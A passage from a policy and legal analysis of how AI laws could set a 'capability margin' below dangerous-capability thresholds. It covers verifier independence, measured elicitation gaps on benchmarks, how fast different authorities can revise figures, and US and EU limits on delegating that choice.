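Evidence from other industries suggests that this worry is justified. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had others repeat some of the measurements, and later tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

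Competition between checkers can make the problem worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied how Fitch's growth affected the two dominant agencies that rate corporate debt, which are paid mostly by the companies they rate. As Fitch gained market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Hadfield and Clark rely on competition to improve methods, but private regulators can also compete by being lenient.

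The FRONTIER Act contains some of the protections used in Gujarat. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, which resembles the repeated measurements there. Rules on conflicts of interest and funding would follow, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the independence of IVOs. But the developer would still choose the verifier, and a rule that assigned IVOs at random would be open to challenge because the bill tells the developer to retain one. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but it leaves the rules to decide whether the same ban applies to IVOs. SB 813 is stricter because it bars designated IVOs from accepting terms that tie their fee to the outcome.

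Losing a licence is a weaker threat than it looks because lenient verification is hard to detect. In Gujarat, repeat chimney measurements exposed lenient auditing. But a margin that is too narrow may go unnoticed for years, because most models that exceed a threshold without safeguards will not cause a catastrophe. The Under Secretary could find out only by repeating the elicitation, which requires the staff and access that an agency would need to set the margin itself. The bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might attract verifiers who could never insure against a catastrophe, but it removes a reason for them to be careful.

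IVOs would also have few potential customers, because few American companies produce frontier systems and fewer still would meet the bill's highest limits. If four IVOs shared five clients, one dissatisfied developer could take away most of an IVO's income. Repeated measurements would still help in such a small market, and a central fund that paid every IVO the same fee would remove much of a developer's power over its verifier.

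## How quickly elicitation gains change and how quickly each authority can respond

People who argue against putting a number in statute assume that estimates of what tests miss change quickly. They often conflate two kinds of change. Users and developers find ways to get more out of a model after it is tested, and developers also release better models. Only gains on the tested model belong in a capability margin, because a new model gets its own test. If one model scores 58 and its successor scores 75, the successor becomes subject to the duty because of its own score, and the older model's margin doesn't change.

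Progress from one model to the next matters to whoever sets the margin because it affects how often testing is needed and how soon a test becomes too easy. But a regulator who mistook that progress for a growing elicitation gap would widen the margin for the wrong reason.

### The 2023 estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put gains on existing models on a single scale. They reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and choosing the best. Each technique raises scores on different benchmarks, and 10% on a maths test is not comparable to 10% on a knowledge quiz. They therefore worked out how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement:

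1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure the same model's performance with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the computation that a model without the technique would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

One of the cases Davidson and colleagues examined was Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths. They estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was equivalent to more than 20 times the training computation. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training computation.

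At the invented rate of 3 points per doubling of effective compute, used earlier to compare testing intervals, a fivefold gain (about 2.3 doublings) would add roughly 7 points, and a twentyfold gain (about 4.3 doublings) would add roughly 13. A single good technique could therefore use up a 10-point margin.

The estimates are rough. The researchers ran no experiments and relied on published results, which may come from benchmarks picked to favour the technique being tested. A high gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. One calculation for a maths benchmark produced a gain of 1.2 million, and the researchers accepted that some of these figures looked implausible. They also suspected that techniques add less when combined.

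The larger problem for setting a margin is that they measured how big the gains were but not how fast the gains arrived. They recommended tracking the gains over time, partly because a rate would help in designing "safety buffers". Gundlach, Brown and colleagues revisited the question with data on 18 newer models but said they had too little data over time to tell how scaffolds had improved. Testers can measure the gap in the worked example (4 points), but nobody appears to have published a measured value for the monthly gain (1 point).

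### One model, two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness, or scaffold, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

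ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which show the pattern.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The two scores came out on the same day, so the difference is an elicitation gap, not a gain over time. ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous capability, so its 37-point gap can't be assumed to hold for a test of biology or hacking. The cause could carry over, though, because a model that keeps losing its plans will do badly at any long task, including a long cyberattack.

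News coverage then confused the two kinds of change. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 54.9 points more than Sol, and the other 37.2 points of the gap came from changing the harness.

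Sol also had an elicitation gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when engineers retained the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex already used both settings, so ordinary users had a more capable system than the one in the official test. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and wanted a higher score. If a law set a trigger score, a developer whose model was close to it would want a lower score and could defend testing without these settings as the neutral choice.

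A later enhancement by an outsider is closer to what the monthly gain is meant to cover. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was promoting its own product and may have used a different set of games, so the claim is weak evidence of the size of the gain. If it is roughly right, outsiders closed most of the 70-point gap to a perfect score without retraining the model.

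### How large the gap is elsewhere

Controlled comparisons have found smaller gaps than the games did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks, which involve work like browsing the web and reading files. Starace registered his predictions in advance and gave each model three attempts per task. Switching scaffolds changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 points on the harder tasks, but changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only 4 to 6.

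On the harder tasks, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. If this holds more widely, regulators cannot expect the elicitation gap to shrink by itself as models improve. However, one of the three scaffolds had different tools, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which weakens the evidence.

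Other tests have found almost no gap:

- METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) recalls earlier tests in which the companies' own coding scaffolds were probably no better than METR's. METR is a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.
- In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, although the number of tokens (chunks of text) consumed per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
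- In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking exercises it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's first trends report also found that better scaffolding consistently improved results on its cyber tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

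These results don't give a general size for the elicitation gap, because it depends on the model, the test and how good the first scaffold was. That is a reason not to set one margin for every risk and every developer. The results do support Gundlach and colleagues' recommendation to measure a system's maximum capability by running it under several scaffolds and taking the best result. Testers who did that with Astra would have recorded 99.9% and had almost no gap left to cover.

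### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI also publishes the best-known figures on speed, but they measure progress from one model to the next. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of hacking exercises, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits a curve through the best models' results over time and reports how many months that length takes to double.

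In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the public the same figure. By February 2026, AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

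Over six months, the task length grows by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubles every 8 months, and about 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months. A regulator could use these figures to decide how soon the next models will need testing, but should not enter them as the monthly gain in the margin formula. AISI deliberately keeps the scaffold simple and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable. The trend therefore leaves out much of the gain from better tools and larger budgets, which is the gain a margin has to cover.

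AISI reported one gain that falls between the two kinds. After publishing its first results, it received a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A law that required testing only for new models could miss such a change, depending on how it defined "new".

METR's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes reasonable use of the trend from one model to the next. METR extrapolated its own measure aggressively over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, but said it could not rule out a significant break in the trend. AISI's cyber trend broke within months of its February estimate.

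### How long it takes to change a number

Measured times exist for US agency rules. For the other authorities there are only deadlines and single cases.

| Authority | Steps | Documented times |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Pass an amending act | No measured average; 38 years for Congress to exempt pesticides from the Delaney Clause |
| US agency | Propose a rule, take and answer comments, publish the final rule, wait 30 to 60 days | 6 months to over 4 years |
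| European Commission, by delegated act | Consult experts, then wait 3 to 6 months for objections | No known use for the AI Act's compute threshold |
| EU code of practice | Revise the text and invite developers to sign again | 11 months for the first edition; a review at least every two years |
| Developer | Approve and publish a new framework | No measured average; California allows 30 days to publish a material change |

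Van Arsdale and Frazier collected agencies' estimates of their average rulemaking time, including 1.5 years for the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years for the Food and Drug Administration. Economically significant rules also need review by a White House office, which typically adds several months, as Bullock and colleagues explain. These figures exclude the time before an agency decides to start a rule, which was most of the delay in the EPA's thirty years without a new lead limit.

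Agencies with "good cause" can sometimes go faster by skipping public comment or the waiting period before a rule takes effect. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule that restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. For decades another agency set weekly limits on sales of farm produce without full notice and comment, because it could not predict the market and the weather a month ahead. Congress can also authorise an agency to put a rule into force and take comments afterwards, or tell it how often to update a figure. Van Arsdale and Frazier expect that minor changes to a definition might take less time than a new rule. Changing one input in a margin formula would probably count as minor.

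Developers can respond fastest, but they have not always updated their published commitments that quickly. The major versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies described earlier came out one or two calendar years apart. Google DeepMind's framework allows, but does not require, the company to test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress suggests its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". Stelling and colleagues scored the framework at 25% on how it accounts for enhancements after training and suggested making the buffer's purpose more explicit.

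The US supercomputer export controls mentioned earlier show that revising a threshold's figure can help as machines get faster, but not once the unit of measurement is obsolete. In the 1990s and early 2000s the rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon became fast enough to count, and the Clinton administration kept revising the figure to avoid harming American computer makers. After the unit became obsolete, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years, according to Bullock and colleagues.

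The manufacturers had good reason to press for those updates, because an outdated figure restricted their exports. A capability margin that has become too narrow places no burden on developers, and the people it exposes to risk may not know about it, so pressure to revise it would probably be weaker. AISI's cyber tests may also be becoming outdated, as the speed limit did. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, so a margin expressed in points on that test would no longer separate the most capable models.

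### A margin that should be 16 points

Suppose new techniques begin to add 2 points a month instead of 1 in the worked example, while testers still miss 4 points. The margin should be 4 + (2 × 6) = 16, and the trigger score should fall from 60 to 54. Until someone changes the margin, a model that scores 58 triggers no duty. Its estimated ability is 62 on the test day, reaches the capability threshold of 70 after four months, and is 74 by the retest at six months. The retest score is 70, so the duty applies two months late.

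An authority could prevent this by widening the margin within four months and applying the new trigger score to models already tested. The next table shows how many models would be missed if the authority took longer. It assumes that everyone accepts the new evidence on the same day, that testers score one new model at 58 on that day and another every three months, and that the gain stays at 2 points a month. Each missed model spends two months above 70 without being subject to the duty.

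| Authority and assumed route | Months until the margin is 16 | Models that pass 70 without the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that acts at once (assumed: one week) | 0.25 | 0 |
| European Commission (assumed: 3 months of drafting, 3 for objections) | 6 | 1 |
| US agency, fastest estimate plus 30 days | 7 | 1 |
| Developer that waits for a yearly review | 12 | 3 |
| US agency, Transportation's average plus 30 days | 19 | 5 |
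| Code containing a number (assumed: a full two-year cycle) | 24 | 7 |
| Congress (assumed: one two-year term) | 24 | 7 |
| US agency, FDA's average plus 30 days | 43 | 13 |

Regulators tend to be faster than legislatures, but their speed depends heavily on the procedure the statute gives them. The gap between a fast agency and a slow one is wider than the gap between an average agency and Congress. The developer's lead also depends on its willingness to act quickly, because a developer that waits for its yearly review lets through more models than a fast agency does.

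The comparison assumes that everyone learns of the change on the same day, which favours public authorities because a developer usually sees the evidence first. The row for a code assumes that the code sets a numerical margin, which the EU's current code does not.

Whoever controls the testing schedule can respond faster by scheduling earlier retests than by changing the margin. With a retest every three months, the right margin is 4 + (2 × 3) = 10, the number already in the law. The model that scored 58 would reach an ability of 68 by its retest and score 64, so the duty would apply before its ability reached 70. Earlier retests do not help with an open-weight model, which would pass 70 after four months and keep improving.

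### Fast revision and noisy estimates

Some of the apparent change in these figures is measurement error. Starace's 28-point gap for Opus on the harder tasks leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. Estimates of progress between models also vary. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months when one model is dropped from the data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, using ten security experts and a different success rate, estimated 5.7 months. In a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone apparently writing for METR agreed that its confidence intervals were large and that it had too few long tasks.

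An authority that adjusts the margin after every estimate will also respond to errors in the estimates. Suppose the right margin stays at 10 points and an agency estimates it every quarter with a standard error of 4 points. By chance, about 7% of the estimates will be 16 or higher. The agency would therefore set the margin at least 6 points too wide about once every four years, and would make smaller unnecessary changes at nearly every review. Some of those changes would narrow the margin and exempt models that should have carried the duty.

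Averaging the last four estimates cuts the standard error to 2 points and the chance of a false reading of 16 to one in 740, but it delays the response to a real change. If the right margin jumps from 10 to 16, the average is 11.5 at the next review, then 13, then 14.5, and reaches 16 only at the fourth. In the worked example, this would still be fast enough for the model that scored 58 if the first of those reviews fell on the day of its test. Three months later the margin would be 13 and the trigger score 57, a month before the model passed 70. A model that scored 55 on the same day would pass 70 after five and a half months, while its score was still below the trigger. The duty would apply only at its six-month retest, half a month late.

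A margin that is too wide burdens developers until someone corrects it, but one that is too narrow may let a dangerous model be released without safeguards and do harm that nobody can undo. That is a reason to widen a margin on thin evidence and to require stronger evidence before narrowing it. Such a rule burdens developers even when the right margin isn't changing. If the agency always used the highest of its last four estimates, the margin would average about 14 points when the right figure was 10, and developers would carry the extra 4 points permanently. Whether the added protection justifies that burden is a political choice.

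Averaging two scores is wrong when they differ because of the test setup. Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, and the mean, 81.3%, describes neither. For a dangerous capability the higher score matters more, because a capable attacker would use the better harness. An authority that set its margin from the lower score would need a very wide margin and would have to revise it whenever someone published a better harness.

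Frequent revision also makes it harder for developers to prepare. A company that needs six months to build stronger security cannot plan for a trigger score that changes every quarter. Gekker and colleagues advise experts to settle capability thresholds while they design a test, because disputes at the final assessment are far more damaging. For the same reason, it would help to agree in advance on how to calculate the margin, including which harnesses count and how many estimates to average. New measurements could then change the margin without reopening the debate over the method.

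## What the law allows legislatures to delegate

If a legislature wants a capability margin to change faster than it can pass laws, it has to let someone else choose or update the number. A developer that objects can then ask a court whether the legislature was allowed to delegate that choice and whether it did. No court appears to have ruled on such a delegation for AI, so the answers come from cases about air pollution, telephone subsidies, coal prices and building stone.

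### The intelligible principle test

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which cannot pass it on. Congress can still leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. Courts check whether Congress stated the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The Supreme Court has struck down provisions for lacking such a principle only twice, both in 1935. One provision let the president ban shipments of oil without any criterion for when to do so, and the other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for trades throughout the economy.

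*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is the closest precedent because it concerned the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety". A lower court had ruled that EPA had no principle for deciding how much pollution was too much. Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, replied that a statute need not be that precise. The Act required limits "requisite" to protect public health, which he read as sufficient but no stricter than necessary, and the Court found this guidance enough. Because some pollutants do harm at any concentration, EPA had to judge how much to allow, and Congress could leave that judgement to the agency. By the same reasoning, an agency could choose between margins of 8 and 12 points when the evidence supported either.

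Scalia also wrote in the ruling that if Congress gave an agency no guidance, the agency could not cure the defect by limiting its own discretion. If Congress told an agency only to "set a margin," the agency could not make the delegation constitutional by publishing a careful formula.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a rate that an agency recalculates every quarter, much as an agency might recalculate a capability margin. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools and libraries. It sets the rate by dividing the expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that percentage of its own revenue. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group,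 argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap itself.

Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Kagan pointed out that a cap of $5 trillion would pass the group's test without restraining the FCC at all. The actual statute required the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which ruled out collecting too much as well as too little. She added that "sufficient" limits an agency only if the statute makes clear what the money is for. The FCC's statute specified who should benefit and what kinds of service they should get.

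The same condition would apply to a capability margin. A statute requiring a margin "sufficient" to keep models from passing the capability threshold before their next test would guide an agency well if it also described the dangerous capability. If developers defined their own thresholds, as they do in California and New York, the word "sufficient" would give the agency much less guidance. The Court also accepted that Congress could tell the FCC to update the subsidised services as technology advanced, so a statute could probably require an agency to revise a margin as elicitation improved.

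Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. According to *Whitman*, it need not tell EPA how to define "country elevators", a type of grain store, but it must give substantial guidance on air quality limits that affect the whole economy. Congress would probably also have to give substantial guidance on a margin that can delay the release of a leading AI model.

The test remains the law for now, although three justices dissented in 2025. One of them, Justice Gorsuch, had proposed in 2019 that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reported in 2024 that some commentators expected the Court to move towards his view, but a year later the majority kept the existing test. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined that majority, raised the possibility of a stricter test for agencies whose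 heads the president cannot dismiss at will. A legislature worried about this could have an ordinary government department set the margin.

### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political significance unless the statute clearly says so. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it struck down a rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The doctrine governs how courts read statutes, so Congress can satisfy it by delegating the decision explicitly.

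It is uncertain whether a capability margin would count as a major question. Widening one from 10 points to 12 looks like a detail, but widening it from 10 to 40 would lower the trigger score in the worked example from 60 to 30. That might bring most general-purpose models under the law, which a court could see as a new regulatory programme.

Bullock and colleagues describe a similar risk with a hypothetical statute that requires licences for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department define and update the technical conditions. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of system that is highly capable despite using little training computation. A court inclined against regulation might decide that the general power to update was not clear enough to allow the new threshold. A statute that relied on compute at first but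 listed capability tests and margins as permitted tools would be easier to defend.

Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Congress usually intends to give the president more freedom. A regulator might argue that a margin for biological weapons or cyberattacks falls in that area. But Kavanaugh was writing only for himself, and a safety duty on companies that sell software to the public is also ordinary domestic regulation.

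### Express and implied power after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court (2024) ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

The dispute over "small electric motors" shows what changed. The statute told the Department of Energy to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for these motors, but did not expressly let it decide which motors were small. The department won in 2011 because the court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Bullock and colleagues explain that a court today would choose between the department's definition and the manufacturers' based on which was more faithful to the statute, unless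 it found that Congress had implicitly let the department define the phrase. The department could still argue that Congress had done so, but they think this argument would probably be less likely to succeed than the old one.

The same problem could arise with a capability margin. Suppose a statute imposes a duty on models "close to" a capability threshold of 70, and the agency has only a general power to make rules. The agency decides that "close" means within 10 points, but a developer whose model scored 63 argues that it means within 5. The court would choose the better reading, so the agency could lose even if its own reading was reasonable.

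In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and cited a nuclear safety law as an example. That law requires companies to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". If the AI statute used such wording after "close to the threshold", the question for the court would become whether 10 points was within the limits of the power and whether the agency had explained its choice.

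Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, requires it. A court that decided what "close" meant would not normally substitute its own estimate of how many points testers miss for the agency's estimate of 4. But it could reject the agency's estimate if the agency had not supported it with evidence or reasons.

*Loper Bright* also mentions statutes that let an agency "fill up the details", and statutes with flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Commentators disagree about how much agency discretion these categories will protect. An analysis from the Center for Progressive Reform notes that the Court's examples of express delegation use the word "define", and leaves open whether a general power to make necessary regulations would be explicit enough. Legal Planet's *Understanding Loper* (2024)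 interprets the "details" category as excluding major questions. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment examined the cases the Court cited for these categories and found that they offer little guidance.

The FRONTIER Act would face this uncertainty because any power to set a margin under it would be implied. Bullock and colleagues also expect agencies to regulate more cautiously now that courts no longer defer to them. An agency could therefore set a narrower margin than the evidence supports to reduce the chance of a lawsuit.

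### Handing the choice to private bodies

Two coal cases set the main limits on delegating federal power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and an agency approved, rejected or changed them. Under these cases, private bodies may advise a public authority, which must make the decision itself.

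In the telephone case, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a private company that prepares the FCC's quarterly projections. The Court accepted the arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, reviews its projections and sets the final percentage. Consumers' Research objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court replied that it did not matter how often the FCC changed them, as long as they could not take effect without its approval.

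A standards body could therefore draft a capability margin, and an agency could adopt its advice almost every time. Automatic adoption of later editions, as under the toy safety law, is riskier because a revision takes effect unless the agency objects in time. Under the FCC's rules, the percentage was also "deemed approved" after 14 days, but the Court stressed that the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the percentage before that period began. If a committee widened a margin from 10 points to 16 and the agency did not object, no official would have made the decision. The margin would be easier to defend if the agency had to publish a short decision on each edition.

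The argument for independent verification organisations (IVOs) depends on whether their findings bind developers. An IVO that recommended a 12-point margin would only be giving advice. But if the Under Secretary's rules forced developers to follow every recommendation within 30 days, a private organisation would be setting a legal requirement with no official decision on it. The FCC lets anyone harmed by its private administrator's actions ask for a fresh review, and a similar appeal to the Under Secretary would help.

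The FRONTIER Act's requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry would also help, because the Court in *Carter Coal* objected partly to private parties regulating people whose interests were adverse to their own. It would not remove the problem entirely, because in 2025 the Court described the doctrine more broadly, as a ban on letting non-governmental entities govern. Justice Jackson doubts that this is a separate constitutional doctrine, but no other justice joined her opinion.

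Letting a developer set its own margin raises less legal difficulty because the developer isn't setting one for its competitors. State laws that require developers to publish and follow their own frameworks therefore probably avoid this objection to delegation.

State legislatures are also bound by their state constitutions, which can limit delegation more strictly than federal law does. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions because a state health council had set its own balance between health and business interests after the legislature failed to agree on one. Developers could make the same objection if New York's new AI office used its power over reporting and publication under the RAISE Act to impose a 10-point margin.

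### Limits in the European Union

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets a legislative act empower the European Commission to supplement or amend the act's "non-essential elements". The act must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only the legislature, normally the European Parliament and the Council, can decide the essential elements.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about sea border patrols. The Council had used a delegated power to adopt rules that let border guards stop and search ships and detain people on them. The Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices between conflicting interests, which the legislature had to make, and because they affected fundamental rights so much that they required the legislature's involvement.

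Whether to have a margin, and which duties it triggers, would probably be essential under this test. The number itself is harder to classify, because it determines how many harmless models are subject to a duty in order to cover the dangerous ones. A legislature could make that political choice without setting the number by specifying how cautious the estimate must be. If the act required the upper end of the testers' range for the elicitation gap (7 points rather than 4 in the worked example), the Commission would calculate the number with much less political discretion. The Commission's power to revise thresholds under Article 51(3) of the AI Act has a stated purpose, but no court appears to have tested whether it complies with Article 290.

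*Meroni* (1958) limits what the EU's main institutions can delegate to other bodies. The Commission's predecessor had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers for scrap metal, and an Italian steel company challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, but not wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy. In 2014 it applied this principle less strictly to a public body, the European Securities and Markets Authority. It upheld the Authority's emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) because the law set conditions for using the power and courts could review each decision. An EU agency could probably set capability margins on similar terms. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so *Meroni* does not prevent it from applying the AI Act.

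European standards bodies are private organisations, but their harmonised standards have legal effects. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that damaged a building. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because the standard was part of EU law. The standard was voluntary, but the Commission had requested it, supervised its preparation and published a reference to it, and products that met it were presumed to comply with the law.

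The Court built on this in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). Two nonprofits had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court annulled the refusal because people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law. A harmonised standard that contained a capability margin would probably have to be available too. Test questions that could help someone build a weapon might be exempt, because EU access rules have a separate exception for public security.

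Neither judgment decided how much discretion *Meroni* lets standards bodies exercise, and legal scholars have long disagreed about it. The question matters more for a capability margin than for the strength of building stone, because a standards committee that set the margin at 10 points would also be deciding how much risk to accept.

EU law limits the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them using methods from international standards. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), a Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that the readings were too low because the machines left open tiny holes in the filters that smokers cover with their fingers and lips. The Court upheld the legislature's choice of methods but held that standards not published in the EU's Official Journal could not bind the public generally, though they could still bind companies with access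 to the official text. The EU could probably require a standard elicitation method on the same basis, even if the method was imperfect.

### Three model clauses

Suppose a bill describes a dangerous capability, names a test, sets the capability threshold at 70 and then adds one of the clauses below. The table separates what US courts have settled from what remains uncertain.

| Clause | Settled | Prediction or open question |
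|---|---|---|
| "An appropriate margin" | Congress can use "appropriate" to give an agency discretion | Whether the clause gives any agency power to fix one number for everyone |
| "A margin set by rule to cover reasonably foreseeable elicitation gains" | Congress can expressly let an agency make rules for a stated purpose | What a court would count as "elicitation gains" |
| "10 points, adjustable by rule" | Congress can set the number itself | How far the agency could move it, and for what reasons |

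The phrase "an appropriate margin" doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. If the duty falls on developers, each one chooses a margin, and a judge may decide years later whether 5 points was appropriate. If an agency tries to set a margin of 10 points for everyone, it may be in the same position as the Department of Energy in the motor case today. Adding "as determined by regulations which the agency shall issue" would remove most of that risk.

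The adjective a statute uses to describe the margin can also affect whether a regulator considers compliance costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had to consider cost when deciding whether it was "appropriate" to regulate power plants. In *Whitman*, it held that EPA could not consider cost when setting limits "requisite" to protect health. Developers could therefore argue that an "appropriate" margin must be narrower if compliance is expensive. In the EU, a law can use "appropriate" to define a duty on developers, as the code of practice already does. A law that delegated the choice of margin to the Commission would probably need more detail to satisfy Article 290.

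The clause on foreseeable gains is the safest of the three under US delegation law because it expressly grants the power and states its purpose. Its main risk is the phrase "elicitation gains". The 10-point margin in the worked example combines 4 points that testers missed with 6 points of expected improvement before the retest. A court might read "gains" as covering only future improvement. The margin would then fall to 6 and the trigger score would rise to 64, so the duty would not apply to the model that scored 63. "Reasonably foreseeable" could also exclude a sudden jump from a technique nobody expected. Defining "elicitation gains" to cover both missed ability and later enhancement would solve the first problem. Letting the agency count the size of past unexpected jumps could reduce the second.

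A statute that sets the margin at "10 points, adjustable by rule" gives developers a number from the first day, and they could not claim that the agency lacked authority to choose it. The power to adjust is more vulnerable because the clause gives no grounds for using it. An agency that could move the margin anywhere between 0 and 70 would have little more guidance than the FCC would under a $5 trillion cap. A court would probably look for limits in the rest of the statute before striking down the clause.

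A court might also read "adjustable" narrowly. In *Whitman*, Scalia relied on *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1994 case in which the Court held that the FCC's power to "modify" a duty to file telephone rates did not let it exempt every long-distance company except the dominant one. A change from 10 points to 16 would probably count as an adjustment, but a change to 40 might not. The agency might also lack the power to replace the test if every new model scored close to 100. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar limit. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the accompanying $100 million cost floor.

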